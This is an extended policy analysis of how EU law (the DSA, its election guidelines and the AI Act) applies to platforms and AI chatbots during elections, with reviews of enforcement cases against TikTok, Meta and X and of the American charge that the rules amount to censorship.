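Before releasing a system, companies should have their own staff and outside experts test it for election risks by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming, and keep a record of the tests. They should then release it in stages, so that problems appear while few people are using it. The Commission does not say how much time should separate a staged release from a vote.

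Companies should measure how accurately the system answers election questions, keep monitoring it, and act when necessary. But the Commission set no minimum score and no common test. One company could ask its chatbot 50 easy questions in English while another asked 5,000 in all the official languages, so their results would not be comparable.

The Commission asks for filters that catch prompts breaking the provider's own terms of service on elections. This lets the provider decide much of what gets filtered. The Commission also asks for measures against illegal, manipulative and disinformation uses, regardless of those terms.

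None of the seven measures involves checking whether a company's chatbot favours a party. The Commission mentions "biased" content when it introduces them, but the measures focus on false information and misuse. A chatbot could quote every manifesto accurately, with links, and still describe one party's more favourably.

### AI content that spreads on platforms

Under paragraph 40, platforms where people share misleading AI content should "consider" the measures. This wording is slightly weaker than for services that generate content, which should have theirs "in place". The Commission suggested that platforms change their terms to sharply reduce the reach of AI content that spreads false claims about the election process, such as invented irregularities. It also suggested that they label deepfakes, give users simple tools for labelling their own AI content, let advertisers declare AI in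 their ads, and test whether people notice the labels.

A lab with no election duties can still affect how well platforms detect AI-generated election content. If someone uses an AI tool to fake a recording of a candidate and posts it on TikTok, TikTok has to deal with the risk, while the company that made the tool has no duty under the election rules. The Commission expects platforms to find such content partly through watermarks and metadata, so if the tool adds none or the person removes them, TikTok has to rely on other signs. A false claim copied from a chatbot into a post will usually look like any other post.

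The November 2026 draft keeps the persistent labels and adds that illegal deepfakes of candidates "should come down fast". This applies only to illegal deepfakes, and a fake recording that breaks the law in one member state may be lawful satire in another, where it would need only a label. None of the five changes in the European Commission's summary covers how chatbots should answer voters, although generative AI was one of the Commission's main reasons for the revision.

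### Where the AI Act overlaps

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, applies to companies of any size, so it covers chatbots that the DSA's election duties do not. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, but private individuals do not have to, so the platform's own label is the main safeguard for deepfakes they make.

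When the European Commission wrote its election guidelines in 2024, it expected the AI Act's machine-readable marks to help large platforms detect AI content, and it asked companies to adopt the marks early. Article 50 has applied since August 2026 under the Act's original timetable, though the EU has allowed some older systems more time to add the marks.

The Act also sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including a risk assessment before they go on the EU market. This category includes systems meant to influence an election or how people vote. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system must be intended to influence elections and people must be directly exposed to its output, as the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains. A campaign chatbot that tries to win over voters would be high-risk, as would an AI tool that matches people with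 parties, but software that only organises a campaign's staff would not.

General-purpose chatbots are the difficult case. The draft excludes those with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that clearly declines to give voting advice or one that provides only neutral facts about elections. The European Partnership for Democracy reads this to mean that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool, and wants the Commission to say so more clearly. That reading is plausible but is in tension with the Commission's test, under which a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". A company that builds a general assistant and adds no election rules has not obviously directed it towards influencing elections.

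Even so, a cautious lab would probably make its chatbot refuse voting advice to stay clear of both sets of rules. The DSA guidelines don't recommend this, and a company could follow them with a chatbot that compares parties on request, as long as it did so accurately and showed its sources. Labs have some time to decide, because the Commission plans to finish these guidelines by the end of 2026 and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, after the French election.

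The Commission is also preparing guidance on the use of AI in elections as part of its wider programme against election interference, the *European Democracy Shield* (2025). It planned a first closed meeting with platform companies for April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Digital platforms called to chip in on EU pledges on AI usage*). It wants political actors to make voluntary commitments on fair and responsible use. These would address the people who run campaigns, whom the DSA's election duties do not bind, but a party that wants to use deepfakes against its opponents can decline to sign.

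### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DSA election duties | Designated services, including any chatbots built into them | In force for services designated before August 2026; ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 |
| 2024 election guidelines | The same services | Current, as recommendations |
| 2026 draft guidelines | The same services | Not yet final |
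| AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that offer AI systems, and people who use them professionally | In force, with extra time for some older systems to add marks |
| AI Act, high-risk rules on elections | Mainly companies that offer AI systems meant to influence votes | From December 2027 |
| Guidance on AI in campaigns | Political actors who choose to sign up | In preparation |

ChatGPT is the only chatbot with its own designation. The separate apps for Gemini, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot have none, and neither do Claude or the assistant from the French company Mistral. Their makers still have to follow Article 50, and some have signed the voluntary general-purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission suggested in 2024 that smaller services with similar risks could use its election guidelines as a "source of inspiration", but it cannot fine them for failing to reduce risks to elections.

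The law firm Burges Salmon expected the makers of other assistants with live web search to study ChatGPT's designation closely, since the same reasoning would apply to those assistants once they reached the user threshold. Although voters could also ask an assistant without web search about the election, it would probably stay outside the rules however popular it became, because it would not meet the definition of a search engine.

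## How has the EU enforced the rules?

The European Commission has opened three investigations that deal with elections, into TikTok, Meta and X. By early December 2026 it had not decided the election questions in any of them, so it had not yet fined a company for failing to protect an election. It did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but over verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. In 2026 it fined two online marketplaces, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), in cases about illegal goods.

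### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that Romanian authorities then sent the Commission classified documents describing mass disinformation campaigns on TikTok, allegedly amplified by networks of automated accounts. The Commission asked TikTok for information within five days. On 5 December it ordered the company to keep its data on election risks for every national election in the EU until the end of March 2025.

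On 6 December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election. Albert (2024) notes in *TikTok and the Romanian elections* that the judges relied partly on Romanian intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December, 23 days after the vote.

The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) describes suspected breaches of Articles 34 and 35. The Commission is examining whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated fake accounts and automated tools from exploiting its recommender system. It is also examining TikTok's policies on political advertisements and paid political content, and whether the company considered the region and language of each national election.

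To win the case, the Commission has to show that TikTok assessed the risks badly or that its measures were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. It does not have to prove that TikTok changed the election result or that a foreign state ran the accounts. What TikTok knew about Romania before the vote, and how many people it had working on Romanian content, may therefore matter more than who paid for the campaign.

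TikTok reported that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. It also reported a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party with mass comments, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). These figures show that the risk was real, but not whether TikTok broke the law, since TikTok found the accounts itself. The report dates the large network to December, after the first round, although that may only be when TikTok discovered it.

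Progress since then has been slow. In January 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that the Commission was still collecting facts and data. The two members called the Commission's reaction "unacceptably slow". On 8 October 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was still asking TikTok for a lot of information, DailyBusiness.ro reported. He said other European elections could supply more evidence, so the case may now cover how TikTok handles elections in general, not just one vote. A broader case could lead to a stronger decision, but each new election also gives the Commission a reason to delay it.

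The investigation may have had some effect even without a decision. TikTok took steps to detect and label political accounts better, and announced a team of 120 experts for Romania's elections. The Commission says it closely monitored these changes during the repeat election in May 2025, but it has not published any measurement of their effect.

In a related TikTok case, the Commission preliminarily found in May 2025 that the company's advertising archive left out essential information about what ads contained, whom they targeted and who paid for them. European Interest's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act* reported that the Commission considered such archives vital for spotting coordinated campaigns, especially in elections. On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok instead of imposing a fine. Because the case concerned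 Article 39, which covers advertising archives, it gives little indication of how the Commission would judge a company's election measures.

### The Meta and X investigations

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta over Facebook and Instagram on 30 April 2024, about five weeks before the European Parliament elections. According to SCL's *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram* (2024), its suspicions covered deceptive advertising, Meta's policy on political content and the lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor election debate in real time. Meta was about to close CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread.

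The complaint about political content concerned Meta's practice of recommending political posts to fewer people. The Commission wanted to know whether this harmed civic discourse and whether Meta had been open about it with users. This differed from the usual charge that EU rules censor speech, because here the Commission was questioning a company's limits on the reach of political posts.

Enforcement has moved furthest on advertising. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. Some used AI to impersonate public figures, but they promoted investments, not candidates. The Commission also objected that the scam risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. It could make the same argument about elections, since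 a company that lists foreign interference as a risk every year and does nothing new about it has a weak defence.

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. This is the finding closest to election monitoring. The Commission does not appear to have made any finding on political posts.

X missed the 28 August 2023 deadline for its first risk assessment. The case against it began a week later, when the Commission sent it questions about civic discourse and electoral processes, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings under Articles 34 and 35 and the rules on reports of illegal content, deceptive design, advertising records and research data. It divided the investigation into four files and has decided three of them.

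The Commission was still investigating X over illegal content and information manipulation when it announced the fine, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In January 2025 it had ordered X to keep documents and asked for access to some of its technical interfaces. A year later it extended its work on X's recommender systems. The Commission's list of enforcement steps showed no preliminary findings on these questions by late July 2026, more than two and a half years after the case began.

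### What the fine on X was for

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, against X for three breaches. None of the breaches concerned which posts X removed or left up, and the Commission did not order X to delete anything.

The largest part of the fine, €45 million, was for the blue tick, under the ban on deceptive design in Article 25. Twitter, as X was then called, used to confirm who was behind an account before giving it the tick. X kept the symbol but sold it to subscribers. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. X also made paying accounts' replies more visible. To learn what the tick meant, a user had to go through three clicks, a pop-up and a separate help page. The Commission rejected X's arguments that people already knew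 the tick's new meaning and that the Commission was imposing its own approach to verification.

Another €35 million of the fine was for X's advertising archive (Article 39). Users had to choose one country, one advertiser and a period before they could search, which made it hard to discover campaigns they had not already heard of. Every report, even an empty one, took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive because X's tool checked for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. A French study searched the archive for the ads shown to a sample of users and found only 58% of them.

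The remaining €40 million was for obstructing researchers who wanted public data (Article 40). X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May. It turned down some researchers only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks inside it. It also banned researchers from collecting posts automatically, a method the Commission considered necessary for studying the recommender system.

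All three breaches matter to elections indirectly. A voter may trust a fake candidate account because it has a tick, and researchers cannot easily trace a hidden advertising campaign without the archive or the data. These breaches are much easier to prove than a failure to manage election risks. The Commission called them "self-explanatory", and Fabbri points out that outsiders could reproduce most of the evidence without confidential information. For example, anyone could time how long the archive tool takes.

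The Commission could have fined X more. It counted the newness of the DSA in X's favour and described the total fine as a relatively small share of worldwide turnover. It treated X, its parent companies and their owner, Elon Musk, as one economic unit and made them jointly responsible for paying. X supplied turnover figures for only one holding company, not for everything Musk controls.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the decision in January 2026, months before the Commission published it, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*. X appealed, and the US government has asked to support the appeal. X is also changing the practices at issue, and the Commission accepted its corrective measures on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X still has reason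 to comply while it appeals, because an appeal does not remove the threat of daily penalties.

### TikTok's feed and Grok

Two other investigations, neither about elections, raise questions that the EU would have to answer to decide an election case, including whether a company can break the law by recommending lawful videos.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed can draw people into "rabbit holes", streams of increasingly similar videos, for instance about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It said TikTok had neither assessed nor reduced this risk properly, as Articles 34 and 35 require. The Commission had already objected to TikTok's endless scrolling in February, and TikTok called those findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026,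 *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that harm can come from repetition even when every video complies with TikTok's rules. TikTok's main remedy is a system that spreads similar videos out, but TikTok did not disclose in its 2025 risk report how much repetition the system allows. It rated the remaining risk as medium partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola objects that these removals are no evidence of how well the system handles the videos TikTok leaves up. The objection is strong, and it would apply equally to a platform that cited the number of fake political accounts it had deleted as proof that its ranking was fair.

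A feed that showed a voter a long run of videos about one candidate would raise a similar legal question, but the remedy would be more contentious. Few people object if TikTok shows a depressed teenager fewer sad videos, but showing fewer videos of a candidate would shrink that candidate's audience, and supporters would want to know who set the limit.

The Grok investigation raises the question of which parts of a service a company has to assess. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask the chatbot to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on X. The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026, and it was still open in early December.

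Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. She argues that Grok is either part of X or one of its "related systems", so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, X would have to assess Grok's answers to voters too, and OpenAI would find it harder to argue that ordinary ChatGPT conversations fall outside its duties.

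Vergnolle also considers the Grok case a minimum test of the law. She argues that images of child abuse are plainly illegal, so if the Commission cannot secure a meaningful result here, it has little chance with disinformation, which is much harder to classify as legal or illegal. Her comparison is fair on legality, but the Grok case also depends on a dispute about the law's scope that would not arise in an investigation into a platform's main feed.

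### Requests, exercises and other early steps

In its 2024 reporting period, the Commission sent the largest platforms about 100 requests for information and opened nine formal proceedings (Euronews (2025)). A request requires a company to answer questions but does not accuse it of breaking the rules. On 14 March 2024, for example, the Commission asked X and other large services, including Google Search, Bing and Facebook, about the risks of content made with generative AI. Two months later it asked Microsoft for more information about Bing's AI features, partly because false answers could mislead voters.

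The Commission's quickest success came from threatening to use its emergency powers. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to impose temporary measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and the Commission made TikTok's commitments binding on 5 August. The Commission lists no such threat in the TikTok, Meta or X election cases. Emergency measures would be harder to justify in those cases because, unlike suspending a rewards scheme, changing a feed during a campaign could affect political speech by favouring one side.

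Before a vote, national regulators and the Commission rely mainly on meetings and practice exercises. In March 2025, two months before Romania's repeat election, the Romanian regulator ANCOM held a round table and a stress test with authorities, platforms and civil-society groups. Von der Leyen, quoted by Romania Insider, said the meetings let participants exchange information and platforms test how prepared they were. These exercises can expose communication problems, such as a platform not answering calls at night. They are less likely to show whether a platform's ranking can be manipulated, because the company would have to test the ranking system itself.

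The disinformation code's Rapid Response System was also available for Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. On its usual timetable, it would have run from 15 March to 19 April. This is weak evidence of enforcement, because the system does not penalise platforms for rejecting reports. Judging how well it worked in Hungary would require knowing how many reports platforms received, how quickly they answered them and how many accounts or posts they acted on.

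Dan Barna, one of the two Romanian members who questioned von der Leyen, wants faster mechanisms instead of findings after the event. The early steps partly meet his demand, but they depend heavily on the platforms' cooperation. The threat of a fine is supposed to encourage that cooperation, but it is less persuasive while no election case has led to a fine.

### Has US pressure slowed the cases?

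The cases have moved at very different speeds. The months in the table run from the opening of each case.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: badges, advertising archive, research data | December 2023 | July 2024 (7 months) | Fine in December 2025 (24 months) |
| Temu: illegal goods | October 2024 | July 2025 (9 months) | Fine in May 2026 (19 months) |
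| AliExpress: illegal goods | March 2024 | June 2025 (15 months) | Fine in July 2026 (28 months) |
| TikTok: rabbit holes | February 2024 | November 2026 (33 months) | Open |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 (31 months) | Open |
| X: manipulation and recommender systems | December 2023 | None by late July 2026 | Open |
| Meta: political content | April 2024 | None announced | Open |
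| TikTok: Romanian election | December 2024 | None announced | Open |

Some evidence suggests that American pressure caused delays. The Commission took 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a fine for X, compared with ten for Temu and 13 for AliExpress, both of which Peers (2026) lists as Chinese companies. Most of those 17 months came after President Trump took office. X also received the smallest fine of the three, although the amounts are hard to compare without each company's turnover. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), published nine days before the X fine, considered geopolitics and the complexity of the law among the possible reasons for the slow pace.

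The European Commission's decision on X suggests that part of the delay had more ordinary causes. X's lawyers asked for wider access to the case file, and the Commission twice extended the deadline for their reply, to late September 2024. X then changed its corporate structure in spring 2025, and in June the Commission had to ask who now owned and controlled it, because it wanted to make the owners liable too. These steps would have taken time under any American president.

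The Commission has also kept acting against American companies since Trump returned to office. It has fined X, opened the Grok investigation, designated ChatGPT and issued several sets of preliminary findings against Meta. It probably would not have done all of this if it had given in to Washington, although US pressure could still have led it to set smaller fines or act later.

The election cases had begun to stall before Trump returned to office. When the Commission issued its findings on X in July 2024, six months before he took office, it left out manipulation and the recommender system. It has also issued no preliminary findings in the TikTok case over Romania, and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. The difficulty of proving that a platform failed to manage election risks therefore explains the stalled cases better than the nationality of the companies does.

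But the US government objects most to rules that affect political speech, so a Commission trying to avoid a dispute with it might delay every election case, whoever owned the platform. The Romanian case would be an obvious one to delay, because American critics have cited Romania as an example of European censorship. The pattern in the table would look much the same if the Commission was struggling with the evidence, avoiding a political fight, or both.

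The Commission denies that politics influences its cases. In 2025 its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that it had taken "swift and decisive action" and was pursuing open investigations as a priority (Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*). After the US government backed X's appeal in September 2026, Regnier said that the Commission was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case", according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). His answer addresses bias more than delay, and Virkkunen's claim of "swift" action is hard to reconcile with the dates in the Romanian case.

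Outsiders can't easily check the Commission's denial of political delay. Fabbri notes that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects, including its requests for information, should stay confidential. Even the full X decision lists letters, meetings and deadlines but no internal discussion of when to act. Records showing that officials held back a ready draft decision during trade talks would support the charge of political delay, while records of unanswered requests to TikTok would support the Commission.

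## Do the election duties amount to censorship?

Some of the EU's election duties limit lawful speech, because the Commission asks platforms to show certain false but legal posts to fewer people. Company documents also suggest that TikTok changed its worldwide rules mainly to comply with the DSA. The evidence is much weaker for the rest of the American charge, that the Commission uses the duties to silence conservatives and Americans.

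### The American case

Vice President JD Vance made the charge at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He told European leaders that he worried less about Russia or China than about a "threat from within", meaning Europe's retreat from values it shared with the United States. His main example was Romania's annulled presidential vote. He argued that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign online advertising could destroy a democracy, it had not been very strong to begin with.

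Vance said little about how the DSA works. Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee gave more detail in two reports, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). The committee subpoenaed ten companies, including Google, Meta, TikTok and, in November 2025, OpenAI, and published some of the emails, slides and meeting notes it received.

The censorship argument is strong even if every official acts in good faith. The DSA treats some lawful content as a risk, does not define harm to "civic discourse", and lets the Commission impose heavy fines. A company unsure what it must restrict will probably restrict more than anyone asked it to. If it applies the same rules worldwide, it removes Americans' posts too. A government that can decide what counts as disinformation during a campaign also has an interest in who wins.

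The committee also alleges a decade-long, bad-faith effort to suppress opinions that threaten the Commission's power. That allegation needs evidence about what officials asked for and what companies did in response.

### Are the voluntary rules voluntary?

The Commission presents its election guidelines as recommendations and the disinformation code as voluntary. The House Judiciary Committee considers both descriptions false. It quotes Meta's notes of a round table on 1 March 2024, when the guidelines were still a draft. According to the notes, Prabhat Agarwal, who leads DSA enforcement at the Commission, told companies that if they departed from the guidelines they would need "alternative measures that are equal or better". The Commission said much the same in its own press release, although the committee presents the remark as a private admission.

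The Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová asked members of the code whether they wanted a new working group on generative AI. In internal emails from June 2023, a Google employee wrote that the company did not "really have a choice" about joining. A colleague explained that the Commission strongly influenced the agenda and pressed for "consensus" when it disagreed with the companies.

In September 2024, Renate Nikolay, a senior official in the department that enforces the DSA, told members that refusing to join the code "could be taken into account" when the Commission judged whether a company was obeying the law. Recital 104 of the DSA already contains this warning, but only for companies that refuse without a proper explanation.

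These documents support the committee's main point, since a company is unlikely to treat an invitation as optional when it comes from the body that can fine it. But the pressure they show is to attend meetings and have measures ready, and in these exchanges no official names an opinion that companies should suppress.

The committee also says that the Commission retaliated against X for leaving the code in May 2023. Investigators later asked about Community Notes, the system in which X's users write corrections to posts, and the first report cited press predictions of a fine above $1 billion. The actual fine was far smaller, and none of it was for Community Notes. The Commission has not yet decided that part of the case, so the charge of retaliation could still prove right.

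### Do the duties reach lawful speech?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, answered the House Judiciary Committee in a letter of 18 February 2025, which the committee printed with its first report. She wrote that the DSA "does not regulate speech" and is "content-agnostic". Other laws define what is illegal, and the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful posts. A platform that removes or demotes a post must tell the user why and allow an appeal.

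Virkkunen is right about removal, but "content-agnostic" is an overstatement. Some of the Commission's recommended election measures apply regardless of what a post says, while others depend entirely on its content.

| Election measure | Does it depend on what a post says? | What happens to a lawful post |
|---|---|---|
| Links to official voting information | No | Nothing |
| Record of recommender changes (2026 draft) | No | Nothing |
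| Action against networks of fake accounts | No, it depends on who runs the accounts and how | It may disappear with the fake account |
| Labels on deepfakes | Partly | It stays up with a label |
| Labels from fact-checkers | Yes | It stays up with a label |
| Less prominence for election disinformation | Yes | Fewer people see it |

The American objection is strongest for the measures in the last two rows. They treat the parties equally only if fact-checkers choose claims evenhandedly, and the Commission cannot guarantee that.

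The right to appeal only partly solves the problem. It works when a platform acts against a single post. But if engineers adjust the recommender system to show a whole class of posts to fewer people, there is no decision about any one post to appeal, and the affected users will probably never hear about the change.

The committee objects that the appeals themselves encourage removal, because a platform that loses a dispute before an outside body has to pay the fee. But users can challenge removals as well as decisions to leave a post up, and the platform pays if it loses either kind of case, so the fee gives it a reason to avoid both mistakes.

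The committee's best-known evidence is an exercise from a Commission workshop on 7 May 2025, attended by about 200 people from platforms, regulators, universities and advocacy groups. In one fictional scenario, the Commission's drafters gave "we need to take back our country" as an example of coded language and illegal hate speech. The committee concluded that Europeans could break the law by posting a common political slogan.

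The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes the rest of the scenario, in which the fictional user had also posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly sent harassing messages to a 16-year-old girl. The exercise therefore doesn't show that the slogan alone is illegal. Still, the drafters were careless to use an ordinary slogan as their example in a document about political speech.

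The workshop papers also include questions about elections, which are more relevant here. Most concern fake accounts, the timing of deepfakes and whether a platform's emergency teams work. One is about what risks "influential accounts" might pose during an election, if any, and whether a platform should change its recommender system or moderation policies because of them. This supports the American case more than the slogan does, since an influential account may belong to a politician who has broken no rule. But it was only a discussion question, and under the ground rules the Commission would take no position on any company's compliance.

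The most troubling evidence comes from outside the election rules. The EU Internet Forum, which the Commission's home affairs department set up in 2015 to fight terrorist recruitment, published a handbook in 2023 on "borderline" content, meaning lawful material that extremists may exploit. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the handbook's categories include "populist rhetoric", "political satire" and "anti-government/anti-EU" content. At a workshop in 2022, the Forum had called for platforms to rank borderline content lower and cut off its advertising money. The handbook is about violent extremism, and companies do not have to follow it, but it is good evidence that Commission officials have advised platforms on limiting lawful political speech.

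### Does EU pressure change what Americans can say?

The committee's strongest documents concern TikTok. In July 2023, TikTok began revising its Community Guidelines, which apply worldwide. An internal document gives the "primary motivation" as "compliance with the Digital Services Act", and a summary from March 2024 describes the changes as "mainly related" to the act. The new rules kept "marginalizing speech", including coded statements that "normalize inequitable treatment", out of the app's main feed. They also covered media "presented out of context", which can include genuine footage.

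This is better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* had, because the company named the law as its reason. But it does not show that the law required each new rule. The DSA also requires platforms to explain their rules clearly, so part of the update may have written down existing practice. The committee quotes no official asking for the rule on coded statements, and it does not estimate how many American posts the changes affected.

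The other examples are weaker. Microsoft listed changes to Bing's terms among possible ways to reduce risk, as Article 35 itself does, and the committee says only that Bing "may have" changed them. YouTube told the Commission that its restrictions on videos about firearms and videos disputing certain election results were in line with its commitments under the disinformation code, but a company writing a compliance report has an incentive to list rules it adopted for other purposes.

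In one case, a removal followed a specific request, but the request was unrelated to elections. In late 2022, the Commission asked YouTube, Twitter and TikTok to look into an American documentary about vaccines that fact-checkers had reported, and to reply in writing. YouTube replied that it had removed the film for breaking its own policies. The DSA's heavier duties did not yet apply, but the companies knew they were coming.

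The committee argues that rules have to be global because separate rules for each country would require users' location data, be expensive and fail whenever someone hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Its own first report weakens part of this argument by describing Polish and French cases in which the platforms refused to remove posts outside the country that had asked. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats therefore argue that companies are free to have regional rules, as they do for other national laws.

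The Democrats' answer is legally sound but understates the cost of keeping separate rules for Europe. Hiding one post in one country is much easier than training moderators and software on a second set of rules. The DSA does not force a company to change its rules for Americans, but it can make a worldwide change cheaper.

### Does enforcement favour some parties?

In its first report, the House Judiciary Committee says that European censorship almost uniformly targets conservatives, and gives three requests from national authorities as examples. A Polish institute reported a post criticising electric cars, French police reported a satirical post about immigration, and German authorities reported a post about a Syrian family that read "deport the whole lot of them". Three posts can't establish a pattern, and none was about an election. TikTok found that the Polish post broke no rule, and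 the French police sent their request in June 2023, before the DSA's duties applied to X.

The Democrats cite Commission figures to show how rare such requests are. Platforms make more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative to enforce their terms, and orders from authorities account for less than 0.001% of removals. These figures address the complaint about individual requests, but not the larger complaint that the DSA leads companies to tighten their terms, because removals under the tighter terms would still count as the companies' own decisions.

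A better example, from the committee's second report, is a TikTok moderation guide dated 22 September 2023, eight days before Slovakia's parliamentary election. In it, TikTok classed "There are only two genders" and similar statements as hate speech, while noting that some of these opinions were common in Slovak political debate. This is fairly strong evidence that a platform restricted one side's lawful opinions during a campaign. The committee blames pressure from the Commission, but by its own account TikTok's worldwide rules already treated misgendering as hate speech in March 2023, months before the election duties applied.

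The committee's evidence on Romania is out of date. The committee quotes TikTok telling the Commission, the day after the annulment, that it had found no network of 25,000 accounts associated with Călin Georgescu's campaign. TikTok has since reported a slightly larger network that promoted him. The later report greatly weakens the early denial as evidence, though it does not prove that Russia was behind the accounts or that the annulment was justified.

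The committee also misdescribes the Meta case as essentially a complaint that Meta censored too little election content. The case is partly about the loss of an election-monitoring tool. Meta's own limits on political posts are also under scrutiny in the case, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to suppress political speech.

A proper test of the bias charge would compare how platforms treated similar posts from different parties before and after the Commission intervened. Unequal totals alone would not show bias, because one party's supporters might use more fake accounts. Neither the committee nor the Commission offers such a comparison. The committee chose which exhibits to publish from tens of thousands of pages, and the Commission keeps most of its requests confidential.

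### Breton's letter to Elon Musk

On 12 August 2024, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA, published a letter to Musk a few hours before Musk was due to interview Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate, live on X. Breton mentioned recent riots in the United Kingdom and warned of "spillovers" into the EU. He reminded Musk that X had to protect freedom of expression but also limit the spread of harmful content linked to major events. He wrote that the Commission would not hesitate to make "full use" of its "toolbox", including temporary measures.

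Breton did not ask X to cancel or edit the interview. The committee claims he promised to look for evidence that the interview had spilled over into the EU, but he wrote about evidence of breaches of the DSA. Even so, he publicly reminded X's owner of possible penalties just before the interview with a presidential candidate, while EU regulators had an open investigation into X. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, accused him of trying to stretch a European law to cover American politics. Jim Jordan, the committee's chair, demanded that he stop interfering in the American election.

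The next day, a Commission spokesperson said that neither its president, Ursula von der Leyen, nor the other commissioners had agreed to the letter's wording or timing. But when Breton replied to Jordan on 21 August, he used Commission letterhead and called it "our letter". He said that the interview was likely to bring a surge of users, which could spread illegal content or disinformation in the EU, and that the Commission would send a similar reminder to any platform in the same position. Jordan answered that, as far as he knew, Breton had sent no such letter about any other American political broadcast, which makes Breton's explanation look weak.

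Breton resigned a month later, after von der Leyen asked France to nominate someone else for the next Commission. The committee notes that he resigned after it sent its letters, but that does not show that the letters were the cause.

American courts would probably have found the letter suspect under the test for jawboning. Breton had regulatory power over X, wrote in a warning tone, and mentioned consequences. But Musk did not act as if he felt threatened. He mocked the letter and went ahead with the interview. The letter is good evidence that a senior official tried to use the DSA to influence American political speech, but not that he succeeded.

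The House Judiciary Committee argues that Breton was not acting alone, because Jourová had raised the American election with TikTok in May 2024. In the emails, TikTok asked whether she wanted to focus mostly on the EU or discuss "both EU and US election preparations", and her office replied that she wanted to discuss both. The committee concludes that the Commission wanted more censorship of content favourable to Trump. The emails contain no such request, and the committee's footnote for this conclusion cites Breton's letter, which he wrote more than two months later.

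### European critics of the law

Some Europeans worry about the DSA without believing that the Commission is campaigning against the right. Jacob Mchangama, a Danish free-speech advocate, wrote in 2022 that the law would make large platforms act as "a privatized censor on behalf of governments" under vague standards. The House Judiciary Committee quotes him with approval, but he objects to the law's design, and his objection would apply whichever parties were in power.

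After riots in France in the summer of 2023, a year before the letter to Musk, Breton suggested that authorities could block platforms that failed to act against calls for violence. The international digital-rights organisation Access Now and other groups asked him to clarify. Access Now announced his reply with the words "no internet shutdowns under DSA" in the headline. The committee cites the same announcement as confirmation that the DSA allows "temporary shutdowns", and Vance said in Munich that EU officials intended to shut down social media during unrest.

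Both accounts are partly true. The DSA allows a court, as a last resort, to temporarily block a service that persists in a serious breach involving crimes that threaten people's lives or safety. False claims about a candidate would not meet that test.

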